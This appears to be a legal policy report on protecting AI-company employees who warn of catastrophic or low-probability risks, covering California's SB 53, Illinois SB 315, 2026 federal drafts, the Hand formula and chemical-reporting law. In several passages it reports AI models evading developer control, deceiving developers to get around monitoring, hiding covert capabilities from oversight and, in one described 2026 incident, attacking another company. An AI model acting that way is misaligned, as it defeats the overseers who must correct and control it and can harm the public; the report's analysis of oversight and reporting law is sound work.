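Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's estimate, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

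Mistakes are common enough to matter when experts dispute the evidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish errors of theory, modeling and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modeling error. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

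One example is a safety analysis for the older particle collider on Long Island, which used about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a planet-destroying strangelet below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate. Two researchers did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, although anyone able to make that observation must live on a planet that survived.

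The same reasoning applies with more force to even smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist who helped assess the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40. If the assessment had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the probability of disaster from a flawed assessment would be 10^-12. That is still tiny, but it is 10^28 times the physicist's figure.

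The disputed-evidence warning is a milder case, since the employer's risk estimate of 0.01% is not extreme. The averaging table applies here if the left-hand column is read as the chance that the employer's analysis is flawed, with a risk of 2% if it is. A 0.1% chance of a flaw hardly changes the total risk, but a chance of about 0.5% contributes as much as the employer's estimate. An error rate of 0.5% would be very low for a test that nobody can yet interpret with confidence.

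### Objections to the formula

The weakest part of this argument is the probability of catastrophe if the safety case is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge fall down. When the two researchers corrected the strangelet argument, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than before. In the one-in-a-billion example, nearly the whole result is the product of two numbers chosen for illustration.

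They reply that a very low figure also needs an argument. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and its safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified such a low number. The reply is fair, but it leaves open how high the number should be. In a dispute over test results, the employee can help to answer that. If the results give some positive reason to suspect misalignment, the concern rests on more than the general fact that experts make mistakes.

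When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because it has almost no room to fall. The objection that uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it is true for an estimate of 50%, but not for one this low.

Ord and colleagues argue that using several independent arguments can reduce the doubt about a safety case. This answers another possible objection, that the formula makes every safety case hopeless because no argument is certain. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%. The black hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider took this approach and included later arguments in case earlier ones failed.

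The arguments have to be independent, however. If all three depend on a single assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they fail together is at least 10%. Anthropic's case on misalignment has this weakness. Its first claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Several later claims depend on this one, because they treat the lack of observed severe misbehavior as evidence that such misbehavior is rare. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that the first claim could be wrong. An employee who found evidence against that claim would have an important warning to give, even without estimating how many people might die.

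### Whether dissenters are unusually alarmed

This report has so far treated the employee's 2% as a serious estimate, but people who send warnings tend to be more worried than their colleagues. Suppose 100 employees see the same results, the true risk is 0.01%, and each makes an honest guess. If their errors follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a typical error of a factor of ten, the highest guess will usually be about 300 times too high, or roughly 3%. We should therefore expect an estimate of around 2% from the most worried employee even when the true risk is only 0.01%.

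The court in *White* had a similar difficulty because it knew that 13 institutions had complained but not what the others thought. The reasonable-belief test can take colleagues' views into account because it considers what the employee could readily have found out. If 99 colleagues saw the same results and were not alarmed, that is relevant.

Employers' estimates have selection problems too. A company decides who writes its safety case, and people who think a model is too dangerous to release may have left or moved to other work. Silence from their colleagues is weak evidence of safety if they could lose their jobs for speaking up, which is the problem whistleblower law exists to solve.

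The selection effect is a good reason to give an employee's estimate less weight, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the test results, which are the same whoever reports them.

### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

Wide disagreement among experts can make a warning more valuable. If every expert put the risk at 1%, an official would learn nothing by asking which of them was right. If half said 2% and half said 0.01%, the average would still be about 1%, but an investigation might show which group had read the evidence correctly. If it found that the employee was right, and the company could then remove the danger, it would prevent 20 expected deaths. The investigation would prevent 10 deaths on average if the chance of that finding were 50%, and 2 if it were 10%.

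This works only if the investigation can settle at least part of the dispute. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed the views of the two groups of forecasters, who were arguing about what would happen over the rest of the century. A dispute over test results is narrower, and investigators could repeat the tests, change the conditions, or check whether the model had recognized that it was being tested. Ord and colleagues recommend having others independently reproduce the results, and using a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively.

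A danger standard could protect a disputed warning that identifies evidence a qualified person could reasonably read as a sign of serious danger, if further work could help show whether that reading is right. A contrary opinion alone would not remove the employee's protection. The employee would still lose it if the contrary opinion showed that the evidence had no bearing on the danger (for instance, because the alarming results came from a different model) and the employee could easily have found this out.

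Existing standards come closer to protecting disputed warnings than their wording suggests. Most require only that the employee's belief be reasonable, so a dispute among experts does not by itself defeat the warning. The disputed-evidence warning is also specific, because it concerns particular results from a particular model. Its main weakness is that even the employee puts the probability of harm at only 2%. A judge who applied *Chambers* strictly could call that improbable, and in Britain it would fall far short of "more probable than not", unless exposure to the risk is enough.

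Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the result could also depend on what the company did after learning of the dispute. If it paid for an independent repeat of the tests and delayed the release until the results came back, it would have a good argument that it responded appropriately. If it simply chose the reading that gave 0.01% and went ahead, the employee would have the better argument.

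## Catastrophic-harm thresholds in state AI laws and federal drafts

California and Illinois have each passed an AI safety law that applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the company has broken no law, both protect an employee's warning only when the danger results from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger standards for federal employees, New Yorkers and British workers set no minimum number of deaths.

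California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Illinois copied most of its wording into the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under a rule like this, a warning of human extinction gains nothing by far exceeding the minimum number of deaths. The employee must still meet the law's requirements on likelihood, which are worded the same for 8 billion deaths as for 51.

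### The layers of California's trigger

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, protects certain employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger stems from a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk adds further conditions.

| Layer | What it requires |
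|---|---|
| Reasonable cause to believe | Good grounds for the warning, though not proof |
| Specific and substantial danger | The developer's activities pose a definite and serious danger to the public |
| Foreseeable and material risk | Somebody could anticipate the harm, and the risk is big enough to matter |
| Material contribution | The model plays a significant part in the harm, but need not be the only cause |
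| Size | More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage or loss exceeds $1 billion |
| Single incident | One incident accounts for the whole total |
| Listed cause | The model does one of three things named in the law |

The three listed causes are:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
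- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes risks from information that people can readily find elsewhere and risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. An employee who believes that a lawful military use of a model could kill thousands of people therefore cannot rely on this clause.

Two of the layers concern likelihood. The first, "specific and substantial danger," is the federal phrase with the adjectives reversed. California's courts do not have to follow *Chambers*, the federal ruling that denies protection to warnings about improbable harms, but they may well look to it. The second, "foreseeable and material risk," is a similar test, and the law defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material."

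An employee could use that vagueness to argue that severity should count, though no wording in the law settles the question. In securities law, courts decide whether a possible event is material partly by weighing its probability against its size, and a California court could read SB 53 the same way. The law requires courts to construe it liberally, and its opening findings call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The employer would reply that the legislature already accounted for severity by setting a numerical threshold, so a court should not weigh it again.

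The text is less restrictive about timing. It sets no time limit within which the harm must occur, and it covers risks from a model's development as well as its release. That helps an employee who wants to speak up before the company has finished training a model.

### Who counts as a covered employee

In both states only a *covered employee* can use the danger clause. The term means someone whose job includes "assessing, managing, or addressing" the chance of a critical safety incident. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

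- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

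*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a broad and a narrow reading of the definition of a covered employee. The broad reading could include anyone responsible for information security, because California's whistleblower chapter also counts thefts of model weights that cause only property loss as incidents. The narrow reading might include only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide. The broad reading is harder to defend in Illinois, which left property loss out of its definition of an incident.

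Suppose an engineer who builds payment features comes across test results suggesting that a model can help make a biological weapon. The engineer is not responsible for that risk, so the danger clause does not protect reporting it to the state attorney general or telling a colleague on the safety team, although the colleague could then make a protected report. The restriction has a rationale, since safety staff are usually better placed to judge a danger, but it makes protection depend on the employee's job instead of the quality of the evidence.

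California's clause does not cover contractors, as LawAI points out, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible.

An employee may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer, because companies do not always publish how much computing power they use. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers.

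### From "critical harm" to 50 people

California's legislature first tried to define an AI catastrophe in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's term, "critical harm", covered weapons that cause "mass casualties", a phrase the bill left undefined, and certain other harms that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

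SB 1047 would have protected employees who reported that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law. People commonly judge whether a risk is unreasonable by how bad the outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so under this wording a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone could be unreasonable when the same chance of a broken arm is not. The bill covered only very large harms, but its likelihood requirement was more flexible than the one that replaced it.

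After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, and SB 53 followed. An analysis for the California Legislature called the new bill "much narrower" than SB 1047. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final version lowered it to more than 50. The final threshold for property damage is twice the one in SB 1047.

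SB 53 also uses the words "assessing, managing, or addressing" to limit which employees the danger clause protects, whereas SB 1047 used them to extend protection to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

Lowering the minimum from 100 to 50 helps employees who fear between 51 and 100 casualties. It does not affect the five test warnings, because four involve at least 1,000 deaths and one involves 20. The legislature did not explain in the law's findings why it chose 50, and the number is not due for review. A state department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but the requirement does not cover "catastrophic risk".

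New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and amendments in 2026 brought its definitions closer to California's. Summaries of the act disagree about whether it protects whistleblowers. An early version of the bill did, but legislators removed that protection before passing the bill in 2025, and the amendments appear not to have restored it. The omission matters less than it would elsewhere because section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects warnings of danger.

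### A severity hurdle and a severity weight

A law can account for severity in two ways. SB 53 and SB 315 use a *severity hurdle*, which sets a minimum size of harm and applies the same likelihood requirement to every harm above it. The alternative is a *severity weight*, which lowers the required likelihood as the harm gets bigger.

Neither law gives a percentage, but suppose a court decided that a danger is "specific and substantial" only if the harm has at least a 10% chance of happening.

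| Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | Fails on size |
| 10% | 51 | 5.1 | Passes |
| 5% | 10,000 | 500 | Fails on likelihood |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million | Fails on likelihood |

Only the warning with the fewest expected deaths passes. The planned-model and extinction warnings in the last two rows would fail for the same reason without the threshold. A catastrophic-harm threshold adds a condition to the test, so if the likelihood requirement stays the same, it can only reduce the number of warnings that the law protects.

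A court could still decide that the likelihood requirement is lower in a law about catastrophes. The best argument for this comes from the law's purpose. Few people at AI companies think a disaster on this scale is more likely than not, so if the harm had to be probable, the danger clause would protect almost nobody. Courts generally avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. By this reasoning, the legislature must have meant to include some improbable harms when it wrote about biological weapons and loss of control.

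That argument may be enough for a 5% risk. It is weaker for a 1 in 1,000 risk, because the clause would still have plenty of use if courts declined to protect warnings about risks below 1%. The employee would also be asking a court to infer that a lower probability is enough when the harm is more severe, a rule the legislature could have included but did not.

### Dangers just outside the definition

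LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not have to be reported. A risk of 50 deaths would not either, because the law's threshold is "more than 50" deaths and serious injuries combined. An accident that killed 20 people and seriously injured another 31 would meet that threshold.

The law also refers to the *risk* of more than 50 casualties, so the employee does not have to predict a particular number. Suppose an accident has a 60% chance of happening and, if it happens, an 80% chance of killing 20 people and a 20% chance of killing 200. The most likely death toll is 20, but the chance of more than 50 deaths is 60% × 20%, or 12%, and an employee could base a warning on that. Uncertainty about the size of a harm can therefore support a warning, if the employee has reasonable grounds for taking the worse outcome seriously.

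The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If criminals use a model in ten separate attacks that kill ten people each, 100 people die, but no single incident reaches 51 deaths. LawAI gives a similar example, in which one model could cause hundreds of deaths through different channels at different times.

The single-incident condition may be less of a problem when a model escapes. The law covers harm "arising from a single incident" in which a model evades control, so an employee could argue that the escape is the incident and that all later deaths arise from it. An employer might answer that each later attack is a separate incident. The employee's reading seems better, because the text lists evading control as something that can itself cause the harm.

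The list of causes has a bigger gap. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without human supervision. LawAI concludes that the law therefore does not cover attacks that a human directs, however large they are, such as when a person uses a model to attack hospitals or power plants while watching its work and telling it what to do next. The law might cover an attack in which a person gives a single order and walks away, since an order at the start is not obviously supervision. But it is safer for an employee to assume that the law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself.

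This gap affects Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, in which users could make a model plan and execute cyberattacks. The attackers are people, and the testers expected tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. SB 53's danger clause would protect the employee only if more than 50 people were also at risk of death or serious injury and the model could attack unsupervised. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the case, because it included harm from a model that gave precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and it counted a series of attacks together.

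In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI model evaded its developer's control and attacked another company, which is a qualifying cause. But an employee who predicted the break-in would still have needed reasonable grounds to fear more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one software company doesn't suggest harm on either scale.

If a company loses control of a model and one person is injured, the company must report this to the state as a critical safety incident. Covered employees are the people whose job is to prevent such incidents, yet the danger clause does not protect a covered employee who warns beforehand that a loss of control might injure one person. LawAI notes that the law gives companies a reason to report incidents while doing less to help employees prevent them.

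The next table applies California's trigger to the five test warnings, assuming that the person is a covered employee and that the deaths arise from a single incident.

| Test warning | Size | Listed cause | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned model | Passes | Passes for a biological weapon; probably fails for a cyberattack that a human directs | Uncertain at 5% |
| Disputed evidence | Passes | Passes if the misaligned model could evade control | Uncertain at 2% |
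| Extinction | Passes | Passes if the system evades control or acts unsupervised | Doubtful at 1 in 1,000 |
| Tiny probability | Passes | Same as for extinction | Fails, because the risk is not material |
| Ordinary | Fails | Probably fails, since a product flaw is not on the list | Would pass at 60% |

Only the ordinary warning easily meets the likelihood requirement, but it is also the only one that describes too small a harm to qualify. The extinction warning is no better off than under *Chambers*, except that the law's purpose offers an argument for protecting it.

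### A second route in Illinois

The danger clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is almost identical to California's, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. California's clause covers any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, so a warning about a frontier developer's smaller model could qualify there but not under SB 315.

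The more important difference is in the state's general Whistleblower Act, which applies to employers in every industry and which SB 315 amends in its final pages. That act already protects an employee who reports an activity that, in the employee's "good faith belief", poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". It doesn't require more than 50 victims, a single incident or a listed cause, and it doesn't limit protection to safety staff. The employee can report to a government agency, a supervisor or a board member. SB 315 includes a provision that it does not limit the older act.

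An Illinois employee with the ordinary warning would not meet the new AI clause's 50-person threshold but could still rely on the general act, so the threshold does little harm there. The general act also makes Illinois a second exception, alongside New York, to Sayidali and colleagues' description of state laws as protecting only reports of violations. SB 315 mainly adds other measures, such as a ban on contracts that block protected disclosures and an anonymous reporting channel inside large companies.

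The general act does not solve the problem of low probability, since an Illinois court might read "substantial and specific danger" as the *Chambers* judges did. It also helps relatively few people, because most of the leading companies are based in California. California could offer similar protection by adding the same danger clause to section 1102.5 of its Labor Code.

### Objections to the threshold

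LawAI mainly objects that "catastrophic risk" is a high bar that employees will find hard to calculate, so those with something important to say will stay quiet. AI risks are new and probabilistic, and the harm a given flaw could do is very hard to estimate. LawAI also calls the numerical threshold unprecedented among laws of this kind, and contrasts it with New York's law, which can cover significant harm to a single person.

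The number of layers adds to the uncertainty. Suppose an employee is 90% sure that a warning meets each of the six layers below "reasonable cause to believe", and that these judgments are independent. The chance that it meets all six is 0.9^6, or about 53%, which leaves the employee with about a 47% chance of having no protection.

That calculation slightly understates the law's protection. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the conditions hold, so a reasonable mistake about one of them does not defeat the claim. But employees have to make this judgment before any court does, and those who may lose their jobs will also worry that a court would disagree.

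Nobody has yet measured the chilling effect. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymized information about warnings from covered employees. These reports will show how many people use the clause, but not how many decided to say nothing.

A defender of the threshold could argue that it fits the law's purpose. SB 53 addresses extreme risks from the most advanced models, and according to its findings, the legislature wanted to alert officials to serious dangers without burdening smaller companies. An attorney general's office that received warnings about every product flaw might miss a warning about a biological weapon.

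This is a good reason to focus the reporting duties the law imposes on companies, but a weaker reason to let a company fire someone for reporting a danger that might kill 20 people. Officials can sort reports by severity after they arrive, and the law already limits the number of reports by covering few companies and only some of their staff.

A second reply is that the definition fits the rest of the law. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also regularly summarize for the state their assessments of risk from using models internally. An employee can use these documents. If a certain capability could lead to a catastrophic risk under the framework, and a test shows that the model has it, the employee does not need to estimate the death toll from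 scratch.

This is the best answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate the threshold. It works when the company has already recognized the kind of danger involved. It helps much less with dangers the company has overlooked, or with unprecedented harms that no framework mentions, which are the cases where an outside authority has the most to learn from an employee.

Defenders can also point out that SB 53 separately protects reports of violations. Any employee, covered or not, can tell a government agency that the company has broken the law, and SB 53 creates several new duties that a company might breach. Large developers must follow their own frameworks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

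In a hypothetical case, the developer of a model called R-4 cuts a shutdown system from the budget before putting the model in charge of data centers. If the company's framework had promised that system, leaving it out could be a violation. An employee could report the broken promise without having to persuade anyone that the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance, or any chance, of causing extinction.

This may be the more useful part of SB 53 for many real warnings. Its weakness is that the company writes the framework. A company that never promised the shutdown system does not violate its framework by operating without one, and a company that did promise it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The threshold also limits SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, which may not cover a company's lie about a danger to 40 people.

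Together, the replies show that SB 53 is much better than the law it supplemented, but not that its danger clause needed a minimum of 50 people. Illinois imposes the same duties on developers and still protects warnings about smaller dangers.

### The 2026 federal proposals

In the second half of 2026, Congress considered several bills and drafts that use similar definitions. Most of their danger triggers determine what a company must do or when the government can stop a model, not when an employee may speak. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a separate proposal and has no numerical threshold.

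| Proposal | Danger test or other condition | What it decides | Whistleblower clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Catastrophic risk | Developers' duties and outside audits | Yes, for reports of violations |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in a single incident | Developers' duties and outside assessments | None reported |
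| Anthropic's draft (October) | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the same figures | Whether a court may block a model | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Emergency orders to stop a model | None reported |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Government approval | Whether a company may release a model | None reported |

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the bill would forbid retaliation against employees and independent contractors who report "a violation of federal AI law". Successful claimants could get their jobs back with double back pay. The clause covers more people than California's, but the summary mentions no protection for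 warnings of danger when the company has complied with the law.

For three years, the same draft would override state laws that specifically target AI model development. SB 53's danger clause applies only to frontier developers, so a court might find that the federal law displaced it. The general statutes in New York and Illinois would probably survive, because the draft exempts generally applicable laws. If the clause is displaced, employees of AI companies in California could lose their protection for warning of danger while gaining better protection for reporting violations.

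In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on oversight of frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill keeps California's figures and the single-incident condition, but it adds "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help somebody make. This would cover at least some of the attacks by human hackers that SB 53 leaves out.

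The bill also takes the severity of harm into account. Outside assessors would check whether a company's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. Once a risk counts as catastrophic, a larger possible harm would call for stronger safeguards even at the same probability. Congress could use similar wording in a whistleblower clause. A month after the bill's introduction, Sayidali and colleagues mentioned whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act but not any in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised the bill.

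In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's thresholds, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the blocking order. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would have to consider the harm the order could do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics said the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

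Anthropic's draft sets the same minimum harm for blocking a model that SB 53 sets for protecting an employee who warns the attorney general about a danger, though the draft also requires that the harm be imminent and that a court hold a hearing. This makes California's threshold for warnings look high. If more than 50 casualties is a reasonable minimum for blocking a model, it is hard to see why a confidential report should need as many.

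The two newest proposals rely less on fixed numbers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as giving the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Requiring the danger to be "immediate" would make sense for emergency orders, but it would be a poor test for warnings because it would exclude warnings about the planned model.

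Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The article compares it with the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. It mentions no whistleblower clause in any of them, but is too brief to show that they have none. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the state protections for warnings would remain.

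A licensing system would make some warnings easier to protect. An employee could report that a company had released a model without approval or hidden required test results, and no court would have to decide how many people might die or how likely that was. An employee who thought the regulator had approved a dangerous model would still need a standard that protects warnings of danger, because the company would have broken no law.

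## Triggers that weigh severity against probability

Unlike the fixed thresholds in California and Illinois, a *severity-weighted trigger* accepts a lower probability as the possible harm grows. The simplest version multiplies the two and compares the result with a fixed number, *k*:

*probability × size of harm ≥ k*

If *k* is one expected death, a danger to 10 people counts once its probability reaches 10%, and a danger to 1,000 people counts at 0.1%. A legislature that wants to protect fewer warnings can choose a higher *k*.

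None of the danger standards for whistleblowers described so far weighs the severity of a harm against its probability. But American judges have used this approach in accident cases since the 1940s, and a version of it in US chemical law determines what companies and their employees must report.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. The owner's bargee, who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the day before. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save it.

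Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame. He put the owner's duty into algebra. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss if the accident happens. The court found that keeping a bargee aboard would have cost less than the expected loss, according to LSD.Law's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, so the owner shared the blame.

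Suppose a bargee costs $10 a day and losing the barge would cost $50,000. If the chance of losing it that day is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50, and the owner should pay for the bargee. At 1 in 10,000 the expected loss is $5, and the owner need not. But if valuable cargo raises the potential loss to $500,000, the expected loss at 1 in 10,000 is again $50, and the owner should pay for the bargee.

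For a warning, the burden includes the cost of checking it. Suppose officials could investigate the disputed-evidence warning for £100,000, and that doing so would have a 10% chance of preventing the disaster if one were coming. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. With 1,000 lives at stake, the investigation is worth its cost if the probability of disaster is above

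*£100,000 ÷ (10% × 1,000 × £1.65 million) = 0.06%*

or about 1 in 1,650. The employee's estimate of 2% is well above this, and the employer's 0.01% is below it.

A legislature could use this kind of reasoning to choose *k*. But it would be a bad test for employees, because they don't know what an investigation would cost. It would also let a company argue that its model is so valuable that even a large risk is worth taking. That argument may be reasonable when deciding whether to release the model, but it has little to do with whether officials should hear about the risk.

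### Leaded gasoline and the meaning of "endanger"

Courts mostly use the Hand formula to decide who pays after an accident. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a harm the government wanted to prevent. The Clean Air Act let the EPA restrict gasoline additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". Refiners had been adding lead since 1923, and about 90% of American gasoline contained it. In 1973 the EPA ordered them to reduce the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The agency had trouble isolating the harm caused by lead in exhaust, because people also absorb lead from food and old paint.

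The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm. One of them, Ethyl Corporation, added that harm must at least be probable. A panel of D.C. Circuit judges threw out the rules, but the full court upheld them by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Judge J. Skelly Wright admitted that the dictionary defines danger in terms of probable harm, but he declined to tie the law to any fixed probability. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so the public is endangered by "a lesser risk of a greater harm" as well as by a greater risk of a lesser harm. The risk needed to justify regulation is therefore "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this is the formula with *k*, in which a harm ten times as large needs only a tenth of the probability to justify regulation.

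Wright relied on a case about a mining company that was dumping asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. Only an unproved medical theory suggested that swallowing the fibers caused cancer. The court in that case still found the water endangered, because cancer is so serious. But since the probability was low, the court gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping instead of ordering it to stop at once.

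Ethyl also argued that plagues and storms endanger a town because their effects are known, whereas nobody had seen lead in exhaust cause a disaster. Wright replied that the absence of past disasters is "inherent in such a threat" and does not mean there is no danger. He thought Congress wanted regulators to act before a disaster, even an unprecedented one. This reasoning is very helpful to an employee who warns of a harm that has never happened.

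The principle has limits. Wright noted that the same court had let the government give only minimal attention to the worst kind of reactor accident because it was so improbable. The dissenters mainly objected to the evidence, which one of them called "shoddy". A sliding scale for probability does not specify how good the evidence has to be, so judges who accept the scale can still disagree about that.

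In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit interpreted the word "endanger", and the US and British whistleblower standards use "danger" or "endangered". An employee could therefore argue that a small chance of an enormous harm is a danger in the ordinary legal sense. This argument has a better chance now because, since 2012, federal employees have been able to take whistleblower appeals to the D.C. Circuit and other courts, not only to the Federal Circuit, which decided *Chambers*. The employer would answer that *Ethyl* concerned an expert agency, to whose judgment courts often defer, and that the whistleblower statute says "substantial and specific danger", which is narrower than "endanger".

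### The duty to report chemical risks

The closest existing model for a severity-weighted whistleblower law is section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which took effect in 1977. It applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain "information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must tell the EPA immediately, unless they know the agency already has the information.

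Like a danger standard, this trigger does not depend on anyone having broken a law. The definition of "substantial risk" is in agency guidance, not in the statute. The EPA issued that guidance in 1978 and republished it with changes in *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk* (2003). The guidance is not binding, but the EPA still presents it to companies on its page *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA*.

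Under the guidance, a substantial risk is one "of considerable concern" because of the seriousness of the effect and "the fact or probability of its occurrence". The weight given to each factor depends on the effect. The gravest effects on human health are so serious that "relatively little weight is given to exposure".

| Effect | Exposure that makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Cancer, birth defects, mutations, death, or serious or prolonged incapacity | The chemical is in commerce |
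| Widespread, unsuspected contamination by a chemical known to cause serious harm | Widespread or significant exposure has happened or is substantially likely |
| A previously unknown tendency to build up in living things, with some non-trivial harm | Widespread exposure is possible |

A company that finds strong evidence that its solvent causes cancer therefore can't withhold that evidence on the grounds that few people use the solvent. No one has to multiply severity by probability, because the agency weighed them in advance by sorting effects into groups and setting a different exposure requirement for each.

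The guidance excludes the burden *B*. In deciding whether a risk is substantial, a company may not consider the chemical's economic or social benefits or the cost of restricting it, a rule that the EPA repeats in its answers to common questions. The government considers those factors later, when it decides what to do. Reporting is a small burden by comparison, since the agency estimated in 2003 that a first report takes an average of 27 hours to prepare.

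#### What evidence the duty requires

The EPA tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence. Preliminary results from an unfinished study can be reportable, and so can a single death if the evidence strongly implicates the chemical. But the evidence should "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical".

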